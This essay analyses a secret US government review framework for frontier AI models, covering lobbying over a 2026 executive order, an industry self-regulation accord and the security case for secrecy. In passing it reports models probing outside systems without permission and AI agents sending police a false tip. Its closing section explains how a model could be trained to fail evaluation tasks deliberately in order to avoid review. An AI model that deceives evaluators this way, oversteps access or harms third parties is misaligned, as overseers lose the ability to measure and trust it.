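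The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how officials could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and give it a new model before an election, while denying the model to the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders cannot check because ONCD has withheld both the framework and the names of the trusted partners. Publishing the framework would reveal any criteria it contains for choosing partners, but the public would also need the names to see whether officials had followed those criteria.

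Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at R Street, has a more basic objection. He told Semafor that the administration was heading for a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden. He argues that developers now need the government's permission in practice before they can sell their products, whatever the June order says. He had already called the directive a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI, in remarks that Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes.

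The Center for American Progress also uses the phrase "de facto licensing", but it wants a very different remedy. It has called on Congress to set clear requirements for frontier models and to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily. Mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override would limit that power. A Just Security article on the June order similarly argues that the order's main flaw was its failure to make review mandatory.

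*What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, from the free-market newsletter Out of Control, argues that licensing AI as the Food and Drug Administration licenses medicines would be bad, but that sudden and unexplained controls like the June directive are worse. Like the Center for American Progress, the newsletter wants Congress to pass a law with clear standards and transparent procedures. It would not welcome a law that required approval before release.

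The signatories also disagree about state AI laws. In January, Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) urged Congress to override, or preempt, some of these laws for a limited time. The R Street Institute posted the same letter as *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*. When the White House recommended preemption in March, Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, said it would in effect leave the country with almost no AI regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Trump AI Framework Would Deliver 'Big Tech's Top Policy Priority'*. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued in *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities* (2026) that the plan would stop states from protecting children.

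Some of Trump's own supporters are pressing for a stronger gatekeeper. In May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other allies of the president urged him to test and approve the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). The coalition seeking publication would therefore probably split soon after the framework came out, and not along party lines, because its members want to read it partly to argue for opposite changes.

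### Can a voluntary process have secret rules?

The obvious objection to these arguments is that the review is voluntary. People need to be able to read a law because the state can punish them for breaking it, but a voluntary process imposes no duties. A developer that dislikes the terms, or has not seen them, can release its model without review. Some outside experts value the order for this reason. ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* describes it as a clear improvement on proposals to turn frontier AI into a licensed industry.

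The reply does little to answer the accountability argument, which is about how officials use their access and whom they favour. Even if every developer joined willingly, officials would still help choose which businesses got a powerful model first. The reply is more relevant to the arguments about predictability and competition, but it holds only if developers really can decline, and the June directive gives reason to doubt that they can.

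The text of the June order is compatible with the directive. The order's ban on licensing, as published in the Federal Register, covers only what "this section" (section 3) authorizes. In section 5, Trump left the agencies' other legal powers untouched and specified that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. Commerce could therefore require a licence for Anthropic's models ten days later without breaching the order. Developers had little reason to expect this because, as the Cato Institute (2026) points out, nothing had previously indicated that the government might use export controls in this way.

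Anthropic had cooperated with testing before the launch, and Commerce acted over an alleged flaw in a model already on sale, so the directive does not show that the government punishes companies for refusing review. But even on Sacks' account, the government compelled the company after it refused a request from officials. Nolan also reports that an administration official told Axios that any future model above the Mythos threshold would have to go through the government before release, which is hard to reconcile with a voluntary process.

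OpenAI's behaviour two weeks later supports the same conclusion. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved the broader release. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree to the limited release, but it did so soon after a competitor lost two models.

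The government's legal power may be weaker than this history suggests. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the export-control argument plausible for a model's weights, because sending them to a foreigner transfers the technology itself. It is far less clear that letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Anthropic might have won in court, but it complied within hours and regained its models in 18 days, probably much sooner than a lawsuit would have ended. A small developer with one product would have even less reason to sue.

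## The administration's case for a voluntary and confidential process

The administration has often argued publicly that AI companies should submit to review by choice, but it has said much less about why the terms of review should stay secret. Most of the reasons officials give support only making the process voluntary, and a voluntary process can have published rules.

### Official explanations for the secrecy

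On 3 August, a White House official told Axios that the administration need not broadcast a document merely because it is unclassified. The official denied any duty to publish but did not describe any harm from publication. When Axios reported on 4 August that the text would stay private, the White House declined to comment. For almost three months, the official's statement was the closest the administration came to explaining why it had not published the framework.

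On 30 October, ONCD gave legal grounds for refusing Protect Democracy's request. According to Bot Mutiny, it wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage" to national security. It also cited the 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and the privileges for presidential communications, deliberation and legal advice. It claimed FOIA's exemption for confidential commercial information only for the messages about trusted partners.

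Government lawyers usually claim every exemption that might apply, so the list of exemptions is weak evidence of why officials chose secrecy in August. ONCD did not explain what in the seven pages would cause the damage. The deliberation claim is also questionable, because that privilege generally protects advice given before a decision, and officials had called the framework complete before they showed it to companies. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) had argued in September that the framework appeared to be unclassified, given the wording of Trump's order, the official's remark and the briefing of private companies.

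TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* attributes to the White House the fuller argument that parts of the evaluation legitimately need to stay secret and that some tests could contain classified information. The argument is plausible, but the article names no official who made it and quotes only the August remark. Outside the lawsuit, no official has publicly explained what harm publication would do.

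### Reasons that others have supplied

Semafor's *View* offered a better defence than the White House did. It argues that nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe, so the government isn't hiding a reliable safety test from the public. The real use of the reviews, it says, is to give the government early notice of what is coming. That could help with both cyberattack and cyberdefence, which a government would want to keep private anyway. The columnist concedes that secrecy does nothing for public confidence, and notes that the government has no secret methods for approving medicines or testing cars.

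If the reviews are mainly meant to gather intelligence, there is less reason to expect officials to publish how the reviews work. But Trump's order also gives chosen companies early access to models, and the columnist doesn't explain why the rules for choosing them should be secret.

Another possible defence is that companies share more when the government keeps their material confidential. A developer in the scheme hands over an unreleased model, perhaps its most valuable asset, and Trump required terms to protect it. Officials have made a similar argument about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws. The 2015 act protects companies from liability and disclosure when they share information about cyber threats. It was due to expire at the end of September, and a senior administration official said that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged", according to The Record,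 as quoted by Protect Democracy.

This is a good reason to protect models, customer lists and reports of unrepaired flaws, but a weak one for withholding the rules, which the White House could publish while keeping that information private. It would apply to the seven-page framework only if the document contained something a company had supplied in confidence, and ONCD did not claim the commercial exemption for the document.

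### Why the administration prefers voluntary review

Trump has been much clearer about regulation. On 19 September he pledged on social media that his administration would not "in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). He has also written that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and warned voters not to kill the "Golden Goose" (Los Angeles Times, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*). He argues that AI supports economic growth and that the United States must stay ahead of China, so rules that slow American developers are dangerous in themselves.

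His policies have mostly followed that view. Trump repealed President Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, and his administration cancelled requirements for developers to share safety test results with the government. The June order brought back something close to those requirements, but as a request. In December 2025 he signed an order aimed at blocking state AI laws, arguing that a patchwork of rules could stifle the industry.

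David Sacks and other advisers worried that even voluntary testing would go too far. They warned that an overzealous process could slow the release of models and hinder innovation, whoever ran it, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had pushed to give security more weight. The voluntary review looks like a compromise between these positions, which may be why officials describe it as a balance between innovation and security.

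Senator Moreno's letter of 5 October, which warned Amodei against alarmism, fits the same position. Lau and colleagues note that Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" in September. If the dangers are exaggerated, a binding law imposes burdens for few benefits, and a voluntary review is a light precaution.

The evidence that voluntary review is faster than legislation comes more from the timing of events than from officials' statements. The agencies finished the framework in 60 days, and company leaders signed the September accord ten days after Trump's post. In Congress, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) surveyed the competing proposals and predicted that none would pass in 2026. A government that wanted some access to new models that summer could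 not have waited for a statute. But Trump's own party caused part of the delay, so speed is a better argument for starting with a voluntary scheme than for keeping one.

The argument about China is harder to judge. A compulsory 30-day review delays a release no longer than a voluntary 30-day review, so most of the burden depends on the review's length. The May draft that Warren and Blumenthal described would have delayed developers far longer than the signed order. A statute is also harder to correct if the tests turn out to be useless. A voluntary scheme, however, depends on what companies hope to get from it. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces". Such companies may cooperate less once a model is worth more to them than the government's goodwill. None of this is a reason for secrecy, because publishing the seven pages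 would not delay any model.

### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump hosted the industry's leaders for lunch at the White House and signed a 308-word document with them, the most public result of his preference for self-regulation. Several companies had disclosed that month that their models had entered or probed outside systems without permission, and Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models on 25 September, and on 28 September it had announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

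The accord's full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump prefers the name "Super Intelligence" for AI and ordered federal agencies the same day to adopt it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for their companies. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia.

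The signatories committed their companies to "four layers of controls and audits", according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. First, each company will run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment. The controls are to cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that models do not hack into systems. Second, an internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board will receive reports from the people running the controls, the internal team and the outside auditor or evaluator. The companies will also meet regularly to update their safety standards.

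The accord is broader than the June order in one respect, because the order defines a covered model only by its cyber capabilities. But the outside auditor assesses only whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company monitors only for attacks on outside systems, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring works while a model tampers with the company's own computers.

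NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties or enforcement mechanism and does not settle who picks the auditors or what standards they apply. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026), Musk called the arrangement "grading each other's homework", which he considered better than companies grading only their own. If he meant that signatories might assess one another, it would be a stretch to call those assessments "independent".

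"They're going to police themselves," Trump told reporters, and he did not present the lack of enforcement as a weakness. He called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution, in a way", and stressed that "the biggest people in the world" had signed it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, more modestly called it a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. A moral obligation can still have some force, since a company that broke a promise made beside the president would be embarrassed if anyone outside the company found out.

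The signatories also left room for a law, writing that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" and that they would carry out the commitments whether or not anyone required them to. They set no date and did not commit to supporting a bill. The statement may still have been useful to the companies. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reports that their leaders were already bracing for a Congress under Democratic control, and a law that copied the four layers would require little of companies that already had them. Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards, while Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

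Warren and Blumenthal cited press reports that Zuckerberg and Huang had helped bring about the accord, but no public draft or meeting record shows what either man changed. Huang had access to the administration, since Axios reported that he had met Trump and Lutnick in Washington the week before the August briefing. Companies normally help write voluntary pledges because they won't sign ones they dislike, but this means the most reluctant signatory can limit what everyone else promises.

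### The Super Intelligence Force

In his 19 September post, Trump also promised an "AI Force" and an AI czar. In early October, the White House unveiled the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is also a member. Clayton is also the new czar, according to Marketplace.

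Trump said the force would keep the United States dominant in AI development. A Wall Street Journal article that Hashim and Irwin cite says it will report on the technology's risks. One group can do both, but its members will sometimes have to choose between them, for example when the world's best model is also a risky one.

The White House has not announced that the force took over or changed the review framework, and the little evidence available suggests that ONCD stayed in charge of the documents. ONCD answered for the agencies in the Protect Democracy case more than three weeks after the force appeared, and the framework it withheld was still the 31 July version. Clayton may still have some influence over reviews because, as director of national intelligence, he oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, whose director decides which models the June order covers.

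### Criticism and replies

The main objection to the administration's case is that a public accord on company practices gives no information about how the government tests the companies' models, including what federal reviewers measured in OpenAI's Astra model. All four layers are inside the companies or under contract to them.

Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that the purpose of an outside evaluation is to have someone other than the developer judge the developer's safety claims. If nobody can see the evaluators' criteria, people have to take the government's word as well as the company's, and may suspect favouritism whether a model passes or fails. The article agrees that officials should withhold details that would help an attacker, but says there is no justification for hiding the definition of a covered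 model. Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations made a similar complaint about "secret, voluntary rules" on the day of the August briefing.

The public could see more of the government's testing before the June order, because CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, published assessments of models. About a week after Trump signed the order, Cairncross and other officials told it to stop while they put the order into effect, according to the Hindustan Times. White House officials also had it take down its May announcement of work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. Asked about the changes, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort" and praised Cairncross for protecting Americans while promoting innovation, but she did not explain why the assessments had to stop.

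The White House was no more specific about the accord. When the Associated Press asked in October how the administration would monitor whether companies kept their promises, the White House repeated that Trump was working with industry to balance innovation and security, the Los Angeles Times reports. It was firmer about companies' obligations to the government. After Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website, the White House said that notifying the government and fixing such problems was "not optional". That is hard to reconcile with self-policing, unless officials can compel a company that stays silent.

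The administration can also scrutinize AI companies through the FTC, which announced after the September lunch that it had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible dangers to consumers. The investigation counters the charge that the government has left everything to the companies, but it does not address the complaint about secret tests.

Outside evaluators may eventually tell the public more. OpenAI has said it will embed external assessors, and Anthropic is bringing in independent evaluators. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that the accord lacks the specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports that were in the voluntary commitments companies made under Biden. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warns that a company can pressure the evaluators it hires. Even frank reports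 from these evaluators would describe the companies' safeguards but not the government's tests.

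## Did company lobbying change the order?

Warren and Blumenthal's central claim is that AI companies got the administration to weaken the June order while officials were drafting it. News reports from May and June partly support this. Companies asked for a much shorter review, and the signed order contained one. There is far less evidence that the companies turned a mandatory scheme into a voluntary one, because the scheme was already voluntary in the draft Trump declined to sign on 21 May.

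### The drafts

In early May the White House was weighing an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new models before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which cites the New York Times. Some officials already preferred a system that gave the government first access but no power to stop a release. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026) describes the discussions as early, and a White House official dismissed talk of an order as speculation.

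If the compulsory version was ever a draft of the order, it did not last long. On 8 May, Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reported that the draft did not require government approval. By 20 May the draft applied only to "covered frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026). The same day, Mitchell (2026), in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, reported that the draft put off deciding what to do when vetting went badly. A power to block releases would have settled that question.

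The draft order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May leaked. Gizmodo, which obtained a copy, reports that companies could voluntarily give the government access to a frontier model up to 90 days before its wider release. The director of the NSA would decide which models were covered, as in the signed order, according to PPC Land. The draft also contained the clause against mandatory licensing that Trump later signed. Lawfare points out that the drafters expected people to call the scheme back-door licensing and wrote a disclaimer into the text.

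The mandatory-review draft that the senators mention is harder to place in the timeline. Li dates it to May but does not name the press report behind it. According to Roll Call (2026), the administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews and then dropped them, so there is little doubt that the idea existed. If ONCD's draft was an early version of the order, officials probably wrote it before Bloomberg's report of 8 May.

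The senators' draft may also have been for a different document. Axios reported on 5 May that ONCD was developing a separate security framework that would require the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Compulsory evaluation and a power to stop deployment would be much less remarkable in that framework, because a government can refuse to use a product without restricting anyone else. If the draft was part of that project, comparing it with the signed order would exaggerate how far the order was weakened.

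The letter's figures fit together if they come from three texts. The 135 days (60 of government evaluation and 75 of limited use) belong to ONCD's mandatory draft, the 90 to the voluntary draft of 21 May and the 30 to the signed order. The step from 135 to 90 does not compare like with like, because some users would have had the model during the 75 days. Counting only the government's own evaluation, the maximum rose from 60 days to 90 when the scheme became voluntary, and then fell by two-thirds. (The 60 days that agencies had to design the framework are unrelated.)

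| Date (2026) | Version | Status | Length of review | Models covered | Power to block release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early May | Options under discussion | Undecided | Not reported | All new models | Officials disagreed | Axios; Tom's Hardware |
| May, day unknown | ONCD draft in the senators' letter | Mandatory | 60 days, then 75 days with limited users | Frontier models, more broadly than later | Yes | Li |
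| 8 May | Draft order | No mandatory tests | Not reported | Not reported | No approval requirement | Bloomberg |
| 21 May | Unsigned order | Voluntary | Up to 90 days | Covered frontier models, as decided by the NSA director | None given; clause against licensing | Gizmodo; PPC Land |
| 24 May | Draft in ONCD's court index | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | ONCD's index |
| 2 June | Signed order | Voluntary | Up to 30 days | Covered frontier models, as decided by the NSA director | None given; same clause | Federal Register |

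Reporters disagreed about how much changed in the last step. CyberScoop wrote that the signed order appeared to make significant concessions to industry. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, a WIRED article, described few substantive changes beyond the shorter review. The known provisions mostly support WIRED's account. The signed order also gives Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, a role in designating covered models, which CSIS highlights. This appears to be a change, since PPC Land does not list her among the officials responsible for that decision in the draft, but it does not obviously favour industry.

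Imprecise reporting has made the last revision look bigger than it was. WIRED wrote that the earlier proposal "would have required" companies to provide access 90 days in advance, but the leaked text made access voluntary.

### ONCD's questions and the companies' red lines

ONCD was in touch with companies before the first reports of an order. Cybersecurity Dive saw a list of ONCD's questions and a 23 April email from Jennifer Belair, the assistant national cyber director for external affairs. ONCD asked how technology companies used AI to protect their networks, how they were preparing for an AI-driven cybersecurity crisis, and how the government could help. POLITICO (2026) obtained a list of technical and policy questions sent to technology and cybersecurity firms.

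This outreach is the most likely source of the 31-item questionnaire, although Li doesn't date the questionnaire and ONCD may have sent several lists. If the questionnaire did come from this outreach, a company answering it in April probably had not seen a review scheme it could object to.

According to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO report, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) began working with the major AI companies at the end of April and met them separately and together. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave feedback and set out red lines on the wording. ONCD's legal counsel asked industry representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements at the start of the meetings.

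TechCentral.ie's source also said that the order never went through the inter-agency process, in which departments formally comment on a draft. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that officials from several departments spent weeks negotiating the language, so perhaps they negotiated informally and skipped the formal clearance. Either way, three companies had a chance to comment on the wording, and some agencies may have had less opportunity to do so.

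The red lines are the closest public match to the senators' claim that executives of these three companies objected to the mandatory draft. But the content of the red lines is not public, and all three companies declined to comment. A refusal to accept compulsory review would support the senators' claim, while a demand that the government protect unreleased models from theft would not.

The evidence on the companies' positions is mixed. Kahn reports that Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the voluntary system in the 21 May draft. This fits the senators' account, since a company that had just fought off a mandatory scheme would have good reason to welcome a voluntary one. But Semafor reports that, the day after Trump signed the order, OpenAI was promoting recommendations to Congress that included mandatory review. If OpenAI did object in May, it may have disliked the length of the process or the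 power to block a release more than the review being mandatory.

The evidence about the length of the review is much better. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) cites three people who said industry officials had pushed to cut the period from 90 days to 14. CNN's sources, in a report carried by The Portland Medium, also said that some of the companies preferred about 14 days. Several AI executives told WIRED that their companies might not be ready to share models 90 days ahead. Industry got a 60-day cut, from 90 days to 30, which was about four-fifths of the 76-day cut it had asked for.

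One source told Cai and colleagues that industry officials also wanted the intelligence community to lead the reviews. By 19 May, the draft gave the NSA the final say on which models were covered. The companies deserve little credit for that, because the intelligence agencies were themselves competing with Commerce to lead the reviews.

### The calls to Trump

David Sacks had stepped down as Trump's AI czar in March but still co-chaired the president's science and technology council, according to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026). He took part in a review of the order that week, and White House officials believed he was generally happy with it. On the night of Wednesday 20 May he began to raise concerns that the voluntary process might one day become mandatory. The next morning he called Trump without telling White House staff and, a senior official told Cai and colleagues,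 "derailed it".

Sacks' fear that reviews might become mandatory makes sense only if they were voluntary in the draft. The Washington Post reported that Sacks and technology leaders made a version of the same argument to Trump, warning that companies would in practice need the government's permission to release a model.

Accounts conflict over what Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk did. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk denied that he had persuaded Trump and wrote that "the president only spoke to me after declining to sign", according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*, an AFP report. Meta also said that Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only after the order was called off. Semafor's sources said that Musk and others had succeeded by appealing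 to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. That could have happened without an early call to Trump.

These denials concern the cancellation, but by Li's description of their letter, the senators link the two men to the later cut from 90 days to 30. Trump signed the revised order 12 days after he called off the first signing, so a conversation on the afternoon of 21 May could still have influenced it. But Musk said he still didn't know what was in the order. If that is true, he probably didn't ask for a particular number of days. Neither man does so in any of these accounts.

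Sacks is the person most directly linked to the 30 days. A source told Axios that he secured the shorter period and kept the framework voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). Another source said that he and Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for the language against licensing. The 21 May draft was already voluntary and already had that language, so Sacks either won those points before then or defended them after the cancellation against a new attempt to make the framework mandatory.

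If there was such an attempt, the senators' mandatory draft could date from late May, which would contradict the order of events in their letter. ONCD's index lists a draft from that period, dated 24 May. Justice Department lawyers' involvement doesn't indicate that the draft was mandatory, because they routinely review executive orders.

It is debatable whether Sacks' intervention counts as company lobbying. He is a venture capitalist, and POLITICO's sources said he was voicing industry concerns. He was also a presidential adviser who attended official briefings and had long opposed regulation. On his podcast in May, he said government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already keeping models like Mythos from the public. He might have pressed for a shorter review even if no company had asked him to.

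### Other explanations for the changes

Disagreement inside the administration could explain the order's voluntary design even if company lobbying had no effect. The officials who spoke to POLITICO described three camps. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Emil Michael, wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos, while Sacks wanted a lighter approach. Wiles and Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look, which is roughly what Trump signed.

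Wiles had already shown that she opposed compulsion. When Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the administration would license AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, she responded on social media that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". NOTUS also describes several weeks of deliberation over how to give agencies early warning while regulating lightly. Given her views, Wiles would have opposed a mandatory draft even without company lobbying. But officials were hearing from companies during the same weeks and may have adopted some of the companies' arguments.

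Legal doubts may also have played a part. A president cannot create a licensing system for private companies by order unless the Constitution or Congress has given him the power to do so. President Biden's AI order had already required companies to report test results, but holding back a product for 135 days, or indefinitely, goes much further.

Trump's officials were sometimes willing to use old statutes, however. In February Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, against Anthropic, and Commerce used export controls on the company ten days after Trump signed the June order. Legal limits are therefore a better explanation for dropping a general power to block models than for dropping compulsory tests. None of the officials quoted in these reports cited legal limits as a reason for dropping either one.

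Trump's views are the simplest explanation for the cancellation. One source told Axios that the main reason was that he "just hates regulation". That fits his public explanation, that the order could get in the way of America's lead over China. After he signed the revised version, the White House posted that oversight of all new models would be "government overreach" and would chill free speech and innovation, PBS reports. But four people told Cai and colleagues that the signing slipped partly because several leading chief executives, invited at short notice, could not attend.

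A dislike of regulation doesn't explain why Trump then signed an order with a 30-day review. Wiles led a group that worked to revive the order, including Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to WIRED, senior aides persuaded Trump that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely. Trump had complained that the order would slow companies down, so a shorter review was the obvious concession to offer him, and the companies' request may have made it more obvious. Lobbying probably helped to shorten the review, with Trump's views making him easy to persuade. Officials who wanted a voluntary design probably influenced that part of the order at least as much as lobbying did.

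### The July edits

Companies were involved in the review framework from at least the start of July. The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reported on 2 July that the government was negotiating with AI companies over benchmarks, timelines and who could have access to new models. An announcement was possible within a week, but the agencies took another month to finish.

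Gioino says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were allowed to edit a draft in late July. Such access seems to have been unusual. On Friday 31 July, the date on the finished framework, several industry sources told CNN that they had not seen draft details, according to Common Dreams' *Progressive Caucus Leader Says Trump 'Too Busy Cashing In' to Regulate AI*. These sources may have worked for other companies, or for the same three but outside the small groups that handled the draft.

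It is not known what the companies wrote or whether officials accepted any of it. Their edits arrived in the last days of July, which left little time for major revisions unless they were part of a month-long exchange. The three companies had no obvious reason to request the reported exemption for open-weight models, because they mainly sell closed models and would face reviews that some of their competitors avoid. They had more to gain from limits on who could handle their models during a review, which the framework reportedly includes. But Trump had already ordered secure handling, so officials might have written those limits without prompting from the companies.

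The July edits can't explain the changes the senators describe, because Trump had already set the 30-day limit and the voluntary design on 2 June. The edits raise a separate question about the details he left to the agencies.

### Consultation, lobbying and improper influence

There is strong evidence of ordinary consultation, in which officials ask the companies affected by a policy for their views. Trump's order required it for the framework. Officials needed to know, for example, how long before launch a model is stable enough to test. They can be criticized for consulting a few large companies under non-disclosure agreements, which made it harder for anyone else to learn what those companies wanted.

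Lobbying is effective when a company asks for a change and officials make it at least partly because of the request. The cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 probably meets this test. Several sources describe the request, it came before the change, and the result was close to what industry wanted. The main doubt is whether Sacks and Trump would have shortened the review anyway. The senators' claim about the move from mandatory to voluntary review is plausible but unproven, because there is no dated request and no public copy of the mandatory text.

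The industry did not get everything it wanted. It asked for 14 days and got 30. A person familiar with its thinking also told Semafor that the order "didn't achieve what a lot of companies were hoping for", but that comment came during a discussion of federal action to override state AI laws and may have had little to do with testing.

Improper influence would require more, such as a favour exchanged for a change in the text or an official who broke ethics rules to help a company. No public evidence shows either. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, accused Trump of taking "millions from AI billionaires", and Common Dreams reports that AI companies gave money to Trump's 2024 campaign and his White House ballroom. Those donations justify questions, but nobody has linked one to a particular draft.

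The amount companies spent on lobbying is even weaker evidence. Görgen notes that Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026. But Anthropic has also backed state transparency rules and given $20 million to a group that wants stricter AI oversight, so its spending does not show which way it pushed on the June order.

### The records that would settle the question

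The most useful record would be ONCD's draft requiring review, with its date and any covering message. These would show whether the draft was a version of the order, and whether officials wrote it before 8 May or after the cancellation. The companies' comments on the draft would show whether they objected to mandatory review or to something else. If their wording appeared in the next version, the senators would have a strong case that lobbying worked.

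The relevant drafts for the cut to 30 days are the one from 24 May and any later ones written before Trump approved the order on the night of 1 June. If a draft written before Zuckerberg and Musk's calls with Trump already said 30 days, the two men did not cause the change. White House phone records could show when they spoke to Trump, but not what they said. Checking whether the companies' July edits affected the final text would require comparing the draft the three companies received, their changes and the seven-page final version.

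The senators asked for the drafts of the order and for the administration's communications with companies, but Li's account of the letter includes no request for messages between officials. Those messages would best test the rival explanations, because they might show what Wiles or Baasch thought of a mandatory review before any company complained. The senators also requested the questionnaire, which would probably reveal the least about why the order changed.

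## Could the framework be published without harming security?

Even if lobbying shaped the policy, officials could be right to keep the review framework private. Publication would do harm if it helped a developer hide what its model can do, or helped an attacker break into a system before it was repaired. The risk of either depends on how much the seven pages reveal about the tests rather than the rules for running them.

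### Procedure and test content

The procedure covers which models qualify, who reviews them, how long the review takes, what happens if a model fails and how a company can contest the result. Test content is the material reviewers use or uncover: questions, attack methods, newly discovered weaknesses, classified information about threats, and company secrets. Exam boards routinely make the same distinction, publishing the syllabus, the length of the exam and the appeals process while keeping the question paper secret.

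Trump made a similar distinction in the June order, which classified only the benchmarking process. According to the text in the Federal Register, the agencies may also share their classified assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", which is an option between publication and secrecy.

It is unclear whether some details could be published safely. The cyber threshold is part of the procedure because it determines which models qualify, but the agencies set it through classified tests. The coalition that wrote to Trump in September asked for the framework's "operational details" in its letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published. Read broadly, that phrase would include where the government stores an unreleased model and who can open the files, both of which a spy would want to know.

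### How disclosure could weaken the tests

Test questions lose much of their value once a developer has them. Suppose the government uses 200 hacking tasks and treats a model as covered if it solves at least 60% of them. A model that can solve 140 tasks (70%) would be covered. A developer that had the tasks and wanted to avoid review could train the model to fail 30 of the ones it can solve. Its score would drop to 55%, but its ability to hack real systems would be almost unchanged. A developer that felt free to decline the review would have little reason to do this, so cheating is a bigger risk if companies feel they have to take part.

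If the test tasks and their solutions are online, a model may look more capable than it is without anyone intending it. Developers train models on text from the internet, so the model may have memorised them.

If reviewers publish a jailbreak they find, anyone can use it until the developer blocks it. A letter from Representative Latta's office cites an April 2026 White House memorandum warning that foreign entities, mostly in China, already use jailbreaks and proxy accounts to extract the capabilities of American models.

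Unrepaired software flaws are even more dangerous, because the AI company usually can't fix them. If a model under review finds a flaw in the software that runs a city's water pumps, the software's maker has to write a patch and every utility has to install it. If reviewers published the flaw on day 5 and the last utility installed the patch on day 40, attackers would have 35 days to use it. Classified threat information poses a different problem, because publishing a test modelled on a foreign intelligence service's methods would reveal to that service that the United States had noticed them.

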